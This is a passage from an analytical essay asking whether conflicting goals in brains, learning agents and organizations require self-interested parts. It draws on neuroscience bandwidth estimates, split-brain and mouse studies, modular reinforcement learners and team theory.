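The same curve gives the long-term interest a way to win, which Ainslie calls bundling. Suppose that $k$ is 1 per day, and that every week a person can have either 10 at once or 18 the next day. Alone, the delayed 18 is worth 9, so the person takes the 10. Now suppose they treat today's choice as also deciding the next two weeks' choices. Three small rewards, a week apart, have a total present value of about 11.9. Three large ones are worth about 12.1, so the person waits. (With only two weeks in the bundle, the small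 rewards are still worth more, at 11.25 against 11.) Bundling can't help someone who discounts at a constant rate, because the same option is worth more in every pair, by the same proportion.

These interests bargain, form resolutions and lose control, so they sound a lot like employees. According to Foxall, the philosopher and economist Don Ross models them as subagents with conflicting utility functions, who play a game until none could do better by changing strategy alone. In another of Ross's models, successive agents each control the person for a while, and earlier agents' investments limit what later ones can do. If these models are literally true, people have many self-interested parts.

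But a model that assigns a utility function to an interest doesn't show that the interest receives anything. Foxall himself enjoys the television and regrets the lost evening. The short-term interest only gets control of the evening and a better chance of controlling the next one, because behavior that leads to reward becomes more likely. If Foxall stopped enjoying television, the interest would fade. An employee's salary, by contrast, doesn't depend on the firm enjoying anything.

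Another of Ross's models shows how such conflict could arise without separate payoffs. One set of brain regions discounts steeply and another gently, each at a constant rate, and the person's choices reflect both. Suppose the steep system keeps 20 percent of a reward's value per day of delay, the patient one keeps 98 percent, and the brain averages the two. A reward of 15 tomorrow is then worth 8.85, less than 10 today. A month in advance, the steep system assigns almost no value to either reward, so the patient system determines the choice and the person prefers the 15. Both systems value the same person's rewards, and each is consistent by itself. The model draws on a brain-scanning experiment in which people chose between sooner and later money, and regions linked to emotion were more active when the money was immediate. That activity doesn't establish that there are two systems with their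 own discount rates, so the model shows only that such conflict is possible.

If persisting counts as a payoff, then anything that tends to preserve its own influence is self-interested. That would include interests and the fear of dogs, but also any pattern in a trained network that survives training because it contributes to a good score. A definition this broad would erase the difference drawn in the reply to Grace, which says that organizations have self-interested parts and trained networks don't. On the narrower definition, which fits employees, brains have no self-interested parts, setting aside whatever conflict imprinted genes cause.

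### How much can the parts of a brain exchange?

The other premise is that the parts of a brain exchange information far more freely than the members of an organization do. In *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) estimate the potential bandwidth of all the neurons in the human cortex at around a terabit (a million million bits) per second, about the capacity of the internet's main links in 2002. They assume that every long-range axon, the fiber along which a neuron sends signals, could carry 100 bits a second.

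The brain never comes close to using this capacity, because signals take energy. Researchers have calculated that the cortex's energy supply limits human cortical neurons to firing less than once a second on average. Most of the wiring is also local. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct connection at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimeter-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for distant neurons. An area can therefore send other areas only a small fraction of what it computes.

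Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated the number of axons in the brain's long-range connections. Brain scans can trace fiber bundles, but they give only the relative strengths of connections. To calibrate the scans, they used the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Earlier researchers had measured its density under a microscope at about 370,000 axons per square millimeter, which, multiplied by its average cross-sectional area, gives about 260 million axons. Rosen and Halgren compared this total with the strength of the same connection in scans of 1,065 people, and used the comparison to convert the scanned strength of every other connection into a number of axons.

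Surprisingly few axons connect most pairs of cortical areas. With the cortex divided into 360 areas, the median connection has about 6,200 axons between two areas in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 between areas in opposite hemispheres. Fewer than 22 percent of the cortex's pyramidal cells, the main neurons that send signals over a distance, project outside their own area. About half of the axons that leave an area go to an adjacent one. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are central to language, account for only about 1 to 3 percent of the axons in the tract between them, though that is still around a million axons in the left hemisphere.

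These estimates could easily be wrong by several times. When Rosen and Halgren repeated the analysis with a different way of tracing the fibers, the medians fell to about 1,100 and 130. The estimates are less likely to be far too low, because the estimated axons already fill about 96 percent of the brain's white matter, leaving little room for more unless axons are thinner than the measurements suggest. *The highways and byways of the brain* (Hilgetag and Zikopoulos, 2022), an independent commentary, also calls the number of fibers "astoundingly small".

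As a rough comparison with people, if each of 6,200 axons fires once a second and each signal carries 2 bits, a typical pair of brain areas can exchange about 12,000 bits a second. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so the connection has roughly 300 times the capacity of one person talking to another. With the lower estimate of 1,100 axons, it still has more than 50 times the capacity. The real rate must be lower, because the figure of 2 bits comes from measurements of single neurons, and neurons that fire together repeat some of the same information. People in companies can also send each other files of any size, but they can take in the contents only as fast as they can read.

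The premise holds as a comparison with organizations, but "freely" is misleading. A brain, like a company, does most of its work locally and passes on short reports. This limit gets worse with size in brains, as it does in companies. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, the number of connections per neuron stays about the same as brains get larger, so larger brains are more sparsely connected, and the human brain is less well connected overall than smaller ones. If sparse connections help keep a person's goals separate, then human pluralism is partly a result of limited bandwidth, and trained networks may not share it.

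### Ten bits a second

Deliberate behavior is far slower than any of this. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

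Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement, because finger speed might be what limits the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and a record holder took around 5.5 seconds to inspect one, a rate of about 12 bits a second. Memory champions reach similar rates when memorizing packs of cards and long strings of binary digits.

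| Channel or task | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells of one eye | 1,600,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve | Up to 100,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typical connection between two areas in one hemisphere | Up to about 12,000 | Calculated from the axon count of Rosen and Halgren |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
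| Memorizing a pack of cards | 18 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 | Zheng and Meister |

A brain's total capacity and the amount of information that reaches a decision are measures of different things. Zheng and Meister measure how far a person narrows down the possible actions in a given task, so hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key a millisecond later does not. Their estimate leaves out everything that went into the choice. Similarly, a jury may hear a month of evidence and deliver one bit, guilty or not guilty, but that doesn't mean the jurors said little to each other.

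The main objection is that the estimate omits the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, report a comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who think that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to this kind of control. Keeping one's balance on a rocky path, for example, takes constant corrections, and they say such control engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) adds that existing estimates all come from people who were using a natural body and a fixed task. Neither point changes the figure much for deliberate choices, which are the ones that matter when goals conflict.

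Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles sensation and movement quickly and in parallel, from an "inner brain", which combines a few selected bits with goals and memories. The inner brain seems to work on one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although comparing them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister admit that they can't explain why. The prefrontal cortex alone has about a billion neurons, yet simulations can make simple decisions with two thousand. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggested that many of the neurons may switch the inner brain between different sets of 10 bits. For instance, a driver who looks at the mirror and then at the speedometer needs different information from each.

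This limit on attention gives a defender of the reply to Grace another way to explain human pluralism. If the brain can give its full attention to only one matter at a time, a person may pursue different goals at different times because they never consider them all together when deciding. For example, someone at a party might think about the cake and not about their diet. A brain would then resemble a company whose departments communicate a lot but whose director considers only one issue at a time.

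The explanation probably covers some conflicts but not all. Ten bits can record the strength of two desires, each on a 32-step scale, so comparing them would take about a second. People also often have both sides of a conflict in mind at once, sometimes for years, as when they agonize over whether to leave a job. A shortage of bandwidth at the moment of decision can't easily explain why those conflicts last. It better explains why nobody works out a ranking in advance that covers every situation.

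### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum. This removes most of the direct communication between the brain's two hemispheres without changing their goals, so it is a natural experiment on whether communication keeps a mind unified.

Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing patients whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut in the 1960s. When they briefly showed a word to the left of where a patient was looking, only the right hemisphere received it. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient would typically claim to have seen nothing, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Outside the laboratory, most patients behave much as they did before the operation.

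Pinto and colleagues (2017) questioned whether split-brain surgery leaves two minds. Wherever something appeared in view, the two patients they tested could report its presence and location, aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without dividing consciousness. Critics replied that simple information such as location could still pass between the hemispheres through pathways below the cortex, or because one hemisphere noticed movements the other had started.

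A fairly small connection may be enough to keep the hemispheres coordinated. Santander and colleagues (2025) scanned patients whose corpus callosum had been completely or partially cut. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was largely uncoordinated. In a patient who still had about a centimeter of fibers at the back, it was coordinated much as in an intact brain. This suggests that an ordinary brain has far more bandwidth between its halves than it needs for coordination, though a single patient can't establish how small a connection would be enough.

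Nearly all of these experiments test what the patient saw, and a patient whose hemispheres see different things could still have a single set of goals. A few cases do concern goals. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked a patient known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell, what job he would choose. He said that he wanted to be a draftsman, but with his left hand he spelled out in letter tiles that he wanted to race cars. Some patients have also reported that their hands worked against each other, with one buttoning a shirt while the other unbuttoned it, usually in the first weeks after surgery.

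Such cases suggest that cutting communication can bring out conflicting goals, or prevent a person from hiding them. But they are rare, and P.S. may have liked both jobs, as many people with an intact brain would. The hemispheres also still share a bloodstream, a body and the structures below the cortex that register hunger and fear, so we would expect their goals to be similar. Most importantly, the surgery tests the effect of removing bandwidth, so even if it reliably produced conflicting goals, this would not show that a mind with plenty of bandwidth has no conflicting goals.

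### Hungry and thirsty mice

A more direct test would be to observe an intact brain while two needs conflict. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test in mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse sat with its head fixed in front of two equally close spouts, one for food and one for water. When it smelled a certain odor, its first lick determined whether it got a drop of food or water. The mouse could repeat this choice hundreds of times, until it had had enough of both.

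The mice took one reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched, rather than eating until full before drinking, satisfying whichever need was greater at each moment, or choosing at random. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 percent of the time. A thirstier mouse was more likely to drink, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did.

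Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once across the cortex and several deeper regions. They focused on the second before the odor arrived, when the mouse could not know that a choice was coming. About 20 percent of the recorded neurons carried significant information about which reward the mouse would choose next. These neurons were spread across the brain, although the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than the cortex. The activity did more than reflect the last reward, because it became less predictive just before a switch.

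To explain the switches, Richman and colleagues treat the brain's current goal as a ball that rolls around a landscape with a valley for food and a valley for water. In simplified form, its position $x$ changes according to

$$dx = -a\,\nabla U(x)\,dt + b\,dW$$

where $U$ is the height of the landscape, $\nabla U$ its slope and $dW$ a small random push. Hunger deepens the food valley and thirst deepens the water valley. The ball usually stays where it is, but sometimes a run of random pushes carries it over the ridge. With a large $b$ the animal would switch constantly, and with a large $a$ it would get stuck.

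The model predicts that a mouse will switch more often if it has to wait longer between choices, even if its needs haven't changed, and this is what the mice did. It also predicts the effect of artificial thirst. When Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds in mice that were only hungry, some bursts made the mice switch to water and others did nothing, so a need changes the odds of a choice but doesn't determine it. Mice that switched kept drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

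In these mice, the current goal is available almost everywhere in the brain, but the needs behind it stay distinct. Thirst doesn't disappear while the mouse is eating. It keeps its own valley and can take over later. This suggests that good communication is not enough to merge goals. A brain can broadcast what it is doing now to a large share of its neurons without combining its reasons for acting into a stable order of priority. Richman and colleagues also found no single region that controlled when the mice switched goals, though they sampled only a small part of the brain and could have missed it.

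The behavior is weaker evidence of goal pluralism than the recordings might suggest. A mouse that will eventually get enough of both loses almost nothing by eating first, so a mouse maximizing a single utility function could be nearly indifferent about the order. If it were also slightly reluctant to switch, it too would eat and drink in long runs. An experimenter could test this by ending sessions early and without warning, so that a mouse that kept eating for too long would go thirsty. A maximizer that had learned this would switch sooner. If the long runs continued even when they left mice thirsty, it would be much harder to attribute them to one fixed ranking of food and water.

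## Can parts built for one purpose still conflict?

So far, the evidence that goal pluralism does not require self-interested parts (C1) has come from human brains, so anyone who suspects that parts of the brain have hidden interests of their own can reject it. A mathematical argument could support C1 without relying on brains. An engineer could design a system for a single purpose and give its parts nothing to gain for themselves. If the best design still contained parts that work against each other, conflict would not require self-interest. This alone would not show that the whole system has several goals.

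### Conflict under limited resources

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system designed for one purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. So conflict can emerge within a collective even if natural selection acts only on the collective. This is surprising because we might expect selection to remove internal conflict, which seems to waste effort.

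These agents are selfish in a weaker sense than employees are, because they push for different things but no agent benefits separately from the whole animal.

The result also depends on resources being limited. With unlimited resources, a seamless process could work out what the conflicting agents would do together and copy it, so it would never perform worse than they do.

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows how a limit on communication between parts can make conflict worthwhile. An animal compares two feeding sites at a time and goes to one. Its only purpose is to get the highest total of food, safety and closeness. Three of its parts each detect one of these qualities. Each can send only a one-bit vote to the part that controls movement, choosing the site that is better on the quality it detects.

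We can count a part as an agent if it always does what would best promote some goal, given what it is able to do. The food part qualifies, with food as its goal, because it always votes for the site with more food. Two agents conflict when they push for different outcomes in the same situation, as the food and safety parts do when the site with more food is also more dangerous.

Suppose that the differences between sites on the three qualities are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Then the animal can't use the votes better than by following the majority. If $a$ is the average size of a difference on one quality, the majority's choice is better than the other site by $3a$ on average when the votes are unanimous, which happens a quarter of the time, and by $a$ otherwise. The overall average is

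$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3a) + \tfrac{3}{4}(a) = 1.5a$$

An animal that could add up the exact differences would do slightly better, at $\sqrt{3}\,a$, or about $1.73a$. The majority rule achieves about 87 percent of that. An animal that always obeyed a single part would get only $a$, or about 58 percent of what exact addition would achieve.

Now suppose that the animal meets these three sites, two at a time.

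| Site | Food | Safety | Closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A beats B on food and closeness, and B beats C on food and safety. But C beats A on safety and closeness, so the animal's choices go in a circle. The sites rank A, B, C by how well they serve its purpose, yet no fixed ranking fits its choices. In this case, conflict among the parts has produced goal pluralism in the whole.

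Better engineering could not simply remove the circle, because Arrow's theorem applies here, as it did to people who judge jobs by several criteria. If the animal responds only to the votes on the two sites in front of it, and goes along with unanimous votes, it can rule out circles only by letting one part decide everything. That animal would be perfectly consistent but would do much worse, at 58 percent instead of 87, so under this limit selection for success would not favor consistency.

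### What happens when the limit is relaxed

The circle disappears if each part sends a second bit, which reports whether the difference it detects is larger than 4, and a vote with a large difference counts three times. When the animal compares A with C, the food part then outvotes the safety and closeness parts by three to two, so the animal chooses A.

Two bits would still allow circles among other sites. But if each part can report the difference to within some error $e$, the sum of the reports is wrong by at most $3e$, so the animal can choose the worse site only if the two totals differ by no more than $3e$. As $e$ shrinks, the remaining inconsistent choices are between sites with closer totals, and the animal loses less by choosing wrongly. With exact reports, the animal follows a single ranking of all possible sites.

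The food part still pushes only for food. With the limit relaxed, the parts still conflict, but the whole is no longer pluralistic, because adding exact reports settles every dispute on one scale. Finding conflicting subagents inside a capable AI system would therefore not be enough to show that the system has conflicting goals.

The difficulty of the animal's choices also matters. With one-bit votes, about one in 18 randomly chosen sets of three sites produces a circle. Ten sites contain 120 such sets, so six or seven of them will be circular on average. A system that chose among more options without better communication among its parts would contradict itself more often. More precise reports prevent large mistakes however many options there are, but only if the parts can measure what they report. A part that had to judge how safe a policy will be in twenty years might have a large $e$ however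 many bits it could send.

The argument from bounded resources applies to very capable systems only where their problems grow faster than their resources. If measurement and communication improve faster than the problems get harder, the argument implies that the system will be inconsistent mainly about things that hardly matter to it.

Whether an odd way of deciding is the best one available also depends on the alternatives. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) describes work that explains seemingly irrational behavior by modeling people as machines with limited resources. But it criticizes a related explanation of why animals value the same food differently in different states, because a complicated strategy is needed only if simple ones fail in some setting, and nobody had demonstrated such a setting. The feeding example is open to a similar objection,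 since an animal that remembered choosing A over B and B over C could refuse to choose C over A. This memory would take resources too, but perhaps fewer than precise reports would.

### Conflict as a by-product of spare parts

*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) gives a different reason why selection might leave conflict in place. It compares two designs with three modules each. In the modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third module follows whichever recommendation is closer to its own. In the unitary design, all three modules connect directly to one another, so a harmful mutation in any of them affects behavior. Bisin and Iantchev prove that, as mutations accumulate, a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run, even if that design uses no less energy.

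Suppose each module has a 10 percent chance of being defective. The unitary design works only if all three modules are sound, as they are in 73 percent of animals. The modular design works if both advisers are sound, or if one adviser and the module that chooses between them are sound, so it works in 97 percent of animals. In 18 percent of animals, exactly one adviser is defective and may disagree with the other, but nine in ten of those animals still behave correctly.

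This fits Bisin and Iantchev's finding that in a stable environment, internal conflict is common but hardly ever affects behavior. It only weakly supports goal pluralism, because the defective adviser is making a mistake. The advantage comes from having a spare adviser, and the disagreement is a side effect.

In their model, conflict itself has a benefit when the environment changes in ways that animals can't detect. Animals whose advisers disagree then respond differently from one another, so they don't all make the same mistake. This benefits the population by spreading its risks, but an individual may die if its defective adviser wins.

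### Learners with a separate module for each need

Proofs about the best possible design don't show how much a learning system would gain from conflicting parts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested this with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each learner had to keep four bodily variables, comparable to water and blood sugar, close to a target of 5. The variables started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 each step. The resource that replenished each variable lay around a different corner of a grid. The learner started in the middle and could see only the nine cells around it. It had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts.

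One type of learner had a single network and a single reward. If $d_i$ is the distance of variable $i$ from its target, this learner's reward was the reduction in

$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

The other type had four modules, each rewarded only for reducing its own $d_i^2$. Each module estimated how good each possible move would be for its variable. The learner then added the four estimates for each move and normally took the move with the highest sum. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and Dulberg and colleagues set the discount on future rewards to the value that worked best for the single network.

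Learners of this kind usually need a period of random moves at the start, or they stick with the first tolerable behavior they find. Dulberg and colleagues phased out these moves over periods ranging from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with a longer period, but the modular learner did at least as well as the best single networks even when its random moves were phased out in one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's moves provide exploration for the others, because when the thirst module moves the learner toward water, the hunger module learns about a part of the grid that it would not have led the learner to.

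In another test, they fixed one variable at 20 halfway through training, so the learner could no longer change it. The modular learner kept the other three variables near their targets, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The same group's journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports these advantages in various environments. It adds that modular learners still coped well as the number of needs increased, and suggests that this may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that the modular design seems more efficient in complex environments.

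The test with the fixed variable is less convincing than it looks, because the two types of learner had different reward formulas. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target. If the other variables are on target except for one, and the learner corrects that one from a distance of 1, the responsible module receives a reward of 1. The single network receives

$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

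Before the change, the same correction would have earned the single network a reward of 1 too. It may have neglected the other three needs because its reward had almost stopped depending on them, rather than because it was undivided. A fairer comparison would be with a single network whose reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, which the 2022 experiment did not include. This objection is weaker for the exploration results, since no variable was stuck in that test.

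It is also debatable whether the modular learner has several goals. It adds its modules' estimates with equal weights, which puts the four needs on one scale. If every module correctly predicted what the whole learner would do later, the sum would be exactly the expected value of the four rewards combined, and the learner would be maximizing a single utility function. But each module learns by a method that assumes it will choose every later move. The hunger module may therefore recommend a step towards food without accounting for the chance that thirst will turn the learner around. The learner departs from a single ranking because the modules' estimates overstate how much control each module has.

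Dulberg and colleagues divided the learner into modules themselves and gave each module its own reward. Their results therefore show at most that such a division can help, not that training produces one. They are even slight evidence that training doesn't readily produce one, since a single network that had split into useful modules might have gained some of the same advantages.

Later studies of dividing learners into modules have had mixed results. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an undivided learner that explored an unfamiliar environment, found two resources and kept its variables in balance. The learner had only two needs, and the paper did not compare it with a modular one, so the result shows only that simple cases don't require division. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided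 networks needed ten times the original training to learn how much to trust their observations, and they still generalized worse than modular ones. But those modules shared the work of a single navigation task and did not have separate goals.

In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025), five different learning algorithms jointly controlled a player in 26 Atari games. The objective and the amount of randomness changed every 200,000 steps, and the algorithm that had recently made the smallest prediction errors got the most influence. The ensemble's win rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 10 to 11 percent for Rainbow, a single learner that combines the same techniques. All five algorithms received the same reward and conflicted only over how to get it. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* similarly describes the brain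 as a democracy whose parties all think they know the right way to solve the problem. A person can have conflicting ideas about how to reach a goal without having conflicting goals.

Jang and Kim also discuss a drawback of division. Earlier researchers had found that the members of an ensemble can learn badly because most of their experience comes from choices that other members made, a problem they called the curse of diversity. Dulberg and colleagues credit the same influence from other members with helping their modules explore, so it may help or hurt depending on how well a module learns from actions it would not have taken. Jang and Kim reduce the problem by training each algorithm mostly on experience that fits its own predictions.

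### The brain as an organization

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) applies the economics of organizations to the brain. In their model, a coordinator divides a fixed supply of oxygen and glucose among three systems. They identify the coordinator with regions at the front of the brain that become active when people do two things at once. Each system performs one task, and performs it worse the further its supply falls short of its needs. The coordinator divides the supply to maximize total performance, but it has information about only one system's needs. Information about the needs of each of the other two is available only to that system.

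Suppose two systems share a supply of 10, and each system's performance loss is the square of its shortage. One system needs 8 and the other needs 4. If both report their needs accurately, the coordinator gives them 7 and 3, and the total loss is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. But if the second system reports a need of 6, the coordinator gives them 6 and 4. The second system now has everything it needs, but the total loss rises to $2^2 = 4$.

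Alonso and colleagues show that the coordinator's best response is to limit what each system can get, with a stricter limit when another system asks for more. Every system has a guaranteed minimum, and it can get more only if another system leaves part of its allocation unused. The coordinator can supply the systems at different rates and treat running out as a request for more, so it doesn't need to ask any questions.

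The model does assume self-interest in the parts. Alonso and colleagues describe each system as caring exclusively about its own task, and without this assumption the second system would have no reason to exaggerate. They base this assumption on the fact that neurons respond only to particular features and keep firing while they detect them. But this is evidence of specialization, which can exist without self-interest. For example, a smoke detector responds only to smoke but doesn't overstate the amount of smoke to get more electricity.

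The assumption matters to the bridge argument because the model's distinctive predictions depend on it. The model predicts that people will perform easy tasks flawlessly even while doing other things, and that a system that needed a lot in the past will continue to get more. Alonso and colleagues say that both predictions match experiments, and that neither would hold if the coordinator knew every system's needs. If honest reporting would give the coordinator that knowledge, the experiments seem to suggest that parts of the brain behave like self-interested employees.

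However, narrow communication might produce similar results, because honest systems that could send only crude signals would also leave the coordinator poorly informed. Persistence can also occur without private information, as in Richman and colleagues' model of hungry and thirsty mice. Even if the model of Alonso and colleagues is right, it is a poor example of goal pluralism, because the coordinator ranks every allocation by total performance and the systems compete over how to serve that one goal.

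### Could training produce subagents by itself?

None of this work shows that a learning process would create conflicting parts without a designer's help. Some AI safety researchers have suggested reasons why it might, but these are conjectures rather than experimental results.

The need to act quickly could lead a brain to develop two planners that run in parallel. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee as soon as it sees how strong the predator is. If planning either response takes time, the animal should prepare both in advance and drop one at the last moment. Researchers could test this idea by training a network on a game in which the fact that determines the best move reaches only the final layer, then checking whether the earlier layers prepare an answer for each possibility. But even if they do, this is a weak source of goal pluralism, because both planners serve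 survival and the predator's strength determines which one acts.

Another conjecture is that training finds small circuits more easily than large ones. Suppose that a circuit works only if each of its $k$ connections has a strength within the right tenth of its range. A randomly chosen network then contains the circuit at a given location with probability $10^{-k}$. Suppose also that four goals could be served either by four separate circuits of 10 connections each, plus 5 connections to switch between them, or by a single circuit of 60 connections. The four circuits and their switch would have a probability of $10^{-45}$, and the single circuit would have a probability of $10^{-60}$. If training tends to find whatever is more common in random networks, it will find the four small circuits. But training doesn't choose networks at random, and the comparison reverses if the goals have enough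 in common for one circuit of 40 connections to serve them all.

Tasks that change over time might have a similar effect. Animals always need food but only sometimes have to hide from predators. It may be easier for evolution or learning to add a separate system for hiding than to rebuild the one for finding food, and a fault in one system would then leave the other working. Like the argument from small circuits, this is a reason to expect separate machinery for separate goals, but it doesn't explain how the system switches between them. If the switch compares everything on one scale, the whole system still has a single ranking.

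A more radical suggestion is that subagents follow from the limits of attention. Nobody can hold an entire future in mind, so people's preferences must attach to thoughts about particular aspects of it. Someone considering a move abroad finds the same future attractive when they think about the new job and painful when they think about leaving their friends. On this view, talk of subagents is a convenient way to describe such preferences, and the brain needs no separate machinery for each subagent.

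This comes closer to goal pluralism than the other conjectures do, because the person ranks the same outcome differently at different times. But limited attention alone doesn't cause conflict. A miser who thinks only about money has a narrow view of the future but ranks outcomes consistently. Conflict arises only when a person's attention shifts between aspects of an outcome and they don't combine what they notice. They can partly make up for this by listing pros and cons, which brings together aspects they couldn't consider all at once. If limited attention keeps people's goals in conflict, such a list should make their choices more consistent without changing their desires.

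## Do organizations whose members share a goal still pursue several?

Evidence for C2, the conclusion that organizations would still pursue several goals without self-interested members, has to come from organizations rather than brains. No company has a staff free of self-interest, but economists have worked out how such a company would behave, and ant colonies and teams of AI agents are similar enough to be informative.

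### Teams with a single payoff

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the mathematical study of organizations with a particularly simple kind, the team. He and Roy Radner later developed this into a general theory, which they set out in a 1972 book. A team, as Radner (2018) defines it, consists of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. If member $i$ sees only $y_i$, and follows a rule $d_i$ that turns this information into an action, a team of two has to find the rules that maximize

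$$E\left[u(d_1(y_1),\, d_2(y_2),\, s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $u$ is the payoff. There is only one $u$, so the members have nothing to bargain over.

Suppose two regional managers share a factory that can fill one order a week. Demand in each region is high half of the time, independently of the other region, and each manager sees only the demand in their own region. Filling an order earns the firm 10 if demand in that region is high and nothing if it is low. If both managers order, the factory fills neither order and the firm loses 4.

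The obvious rule is to order whenever local demand is high. Both managers then order a quarter of the time, exactly one orders half of the time, and the firm earns an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) - \tfrac{1}{4}(4) = 4$$

The firm would do better, averaging 5, if one of the managers never ordered. Both managers would want this, although customers in that manager's region might suspect favoritism. If the managers told each other what they saw, their orders would never collide, and they would fill a valuable order whenever demand was high in at least one region. That happens three quarters of the time, so the average would rise to 7.5. A single bit of communication is enough, because the first manager can say whether they are ordering, and the second can order only if the first is not.

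The managers of the two regions rank every outcome the same way, and either would gladly have withdrawn their order if they had known about the other one. This is failed coordination rather than goal pluralism, though someone who saw only the colliding orders might think the regions were fighting over the factory. We can distinguish the two by asking whether a disagreement would survive if everyone knew what everyone else knew, including one another's plans. If two managers agree about what each option would lead to and still disagree about which is better, they have different goals.

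Gaba and Joseph trace some conflicts to differences in information. By this test, such a conflict is closer to the colliding orders than to a conflict of goals, unless it continues after the information is shared.

A team whose members share a goal can still lack a fixed ranking when communication is limited, as did the animal whose parts could send only one-bit votes. Team theory therefore gives C2 some support, but only for organizations with limited communication, and that support weakens as communication improves.

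Real managers also care about their own pay. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked whether a firm could pay self-interested managers in a way that made them act as a team. Paying them only for making the right decision would require the head of the firm to know what that decision was. Giving everyone a share of the profits requires no such knowledge, but it spreads the cost of one manager's mistake over everybody. Groves found a third kind of rule for firms whose divisions affect one another only through the head's decisions. In essence, each manager's pay depends on how those decisions affect the other divisions as well as their own.

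In the example of the brain systems that shared a supply of 10, one system could reduce its own loss by signaling more need than it had, but this doubled the total loss. A manager in that position whose pay depended on both results would therefore report their needs honestly.

Pay of this kind suggests a way to test C2. If departments kept pursuing conflicting goals in a firm where nobody could profit from it, the cause would have to be something other than self-interest. Groves assumes that managers care only about their pay. If a sales manager values sales for their own sake, Groves's rule gives the manager a reason to act as if they didn't, but it doesn't remove the goal.

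### Can departments learn different goals?

James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that people come to value their department's task for its own sake. Nobody could pursue a firm's goal as a whole, so the firm divides it into smaller goals and gives each to a department. People in the department then receive information mostly about their own task, talk mostly to one another, and notice and remember what fits that task. Over time, they treat the smaller goal as an end in itself. Self-interest may speed this up but isn't necessary.

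Richard Cyert and March added, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), that firms can live with inconsistent goals by attending to them one at a time. A firm under pressure to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers may do first one and then the other. Suppose a factory can make goods in long runs, which are cheap but leave customers waiting, or in short runs, which cost more but allow prompt delivery. In January, a report on costs leads the managers to choose long runs. In June, complaints lead them to choose short ones. If the managers learned something new from the complaints, they changed their choice because they had better information. But if they already knew in January exactly how much customers would mind waiting, they have ranked the same two outcomes in opposite ways, which can happen even when no manager gains from the change.

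Shifting attention is the most promising mechanism for C2, because it resembles how a person's attention can shift between the attractive and painful aspects of moving abroad. But in practice it is hard to separate from self-interest. Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals, and a cost report may get attention because the finance director's bonus depends on it. Their theory therefore doesn't show that shifts of attention would keep a firm pursuing several goals if all its members were devoted to it.

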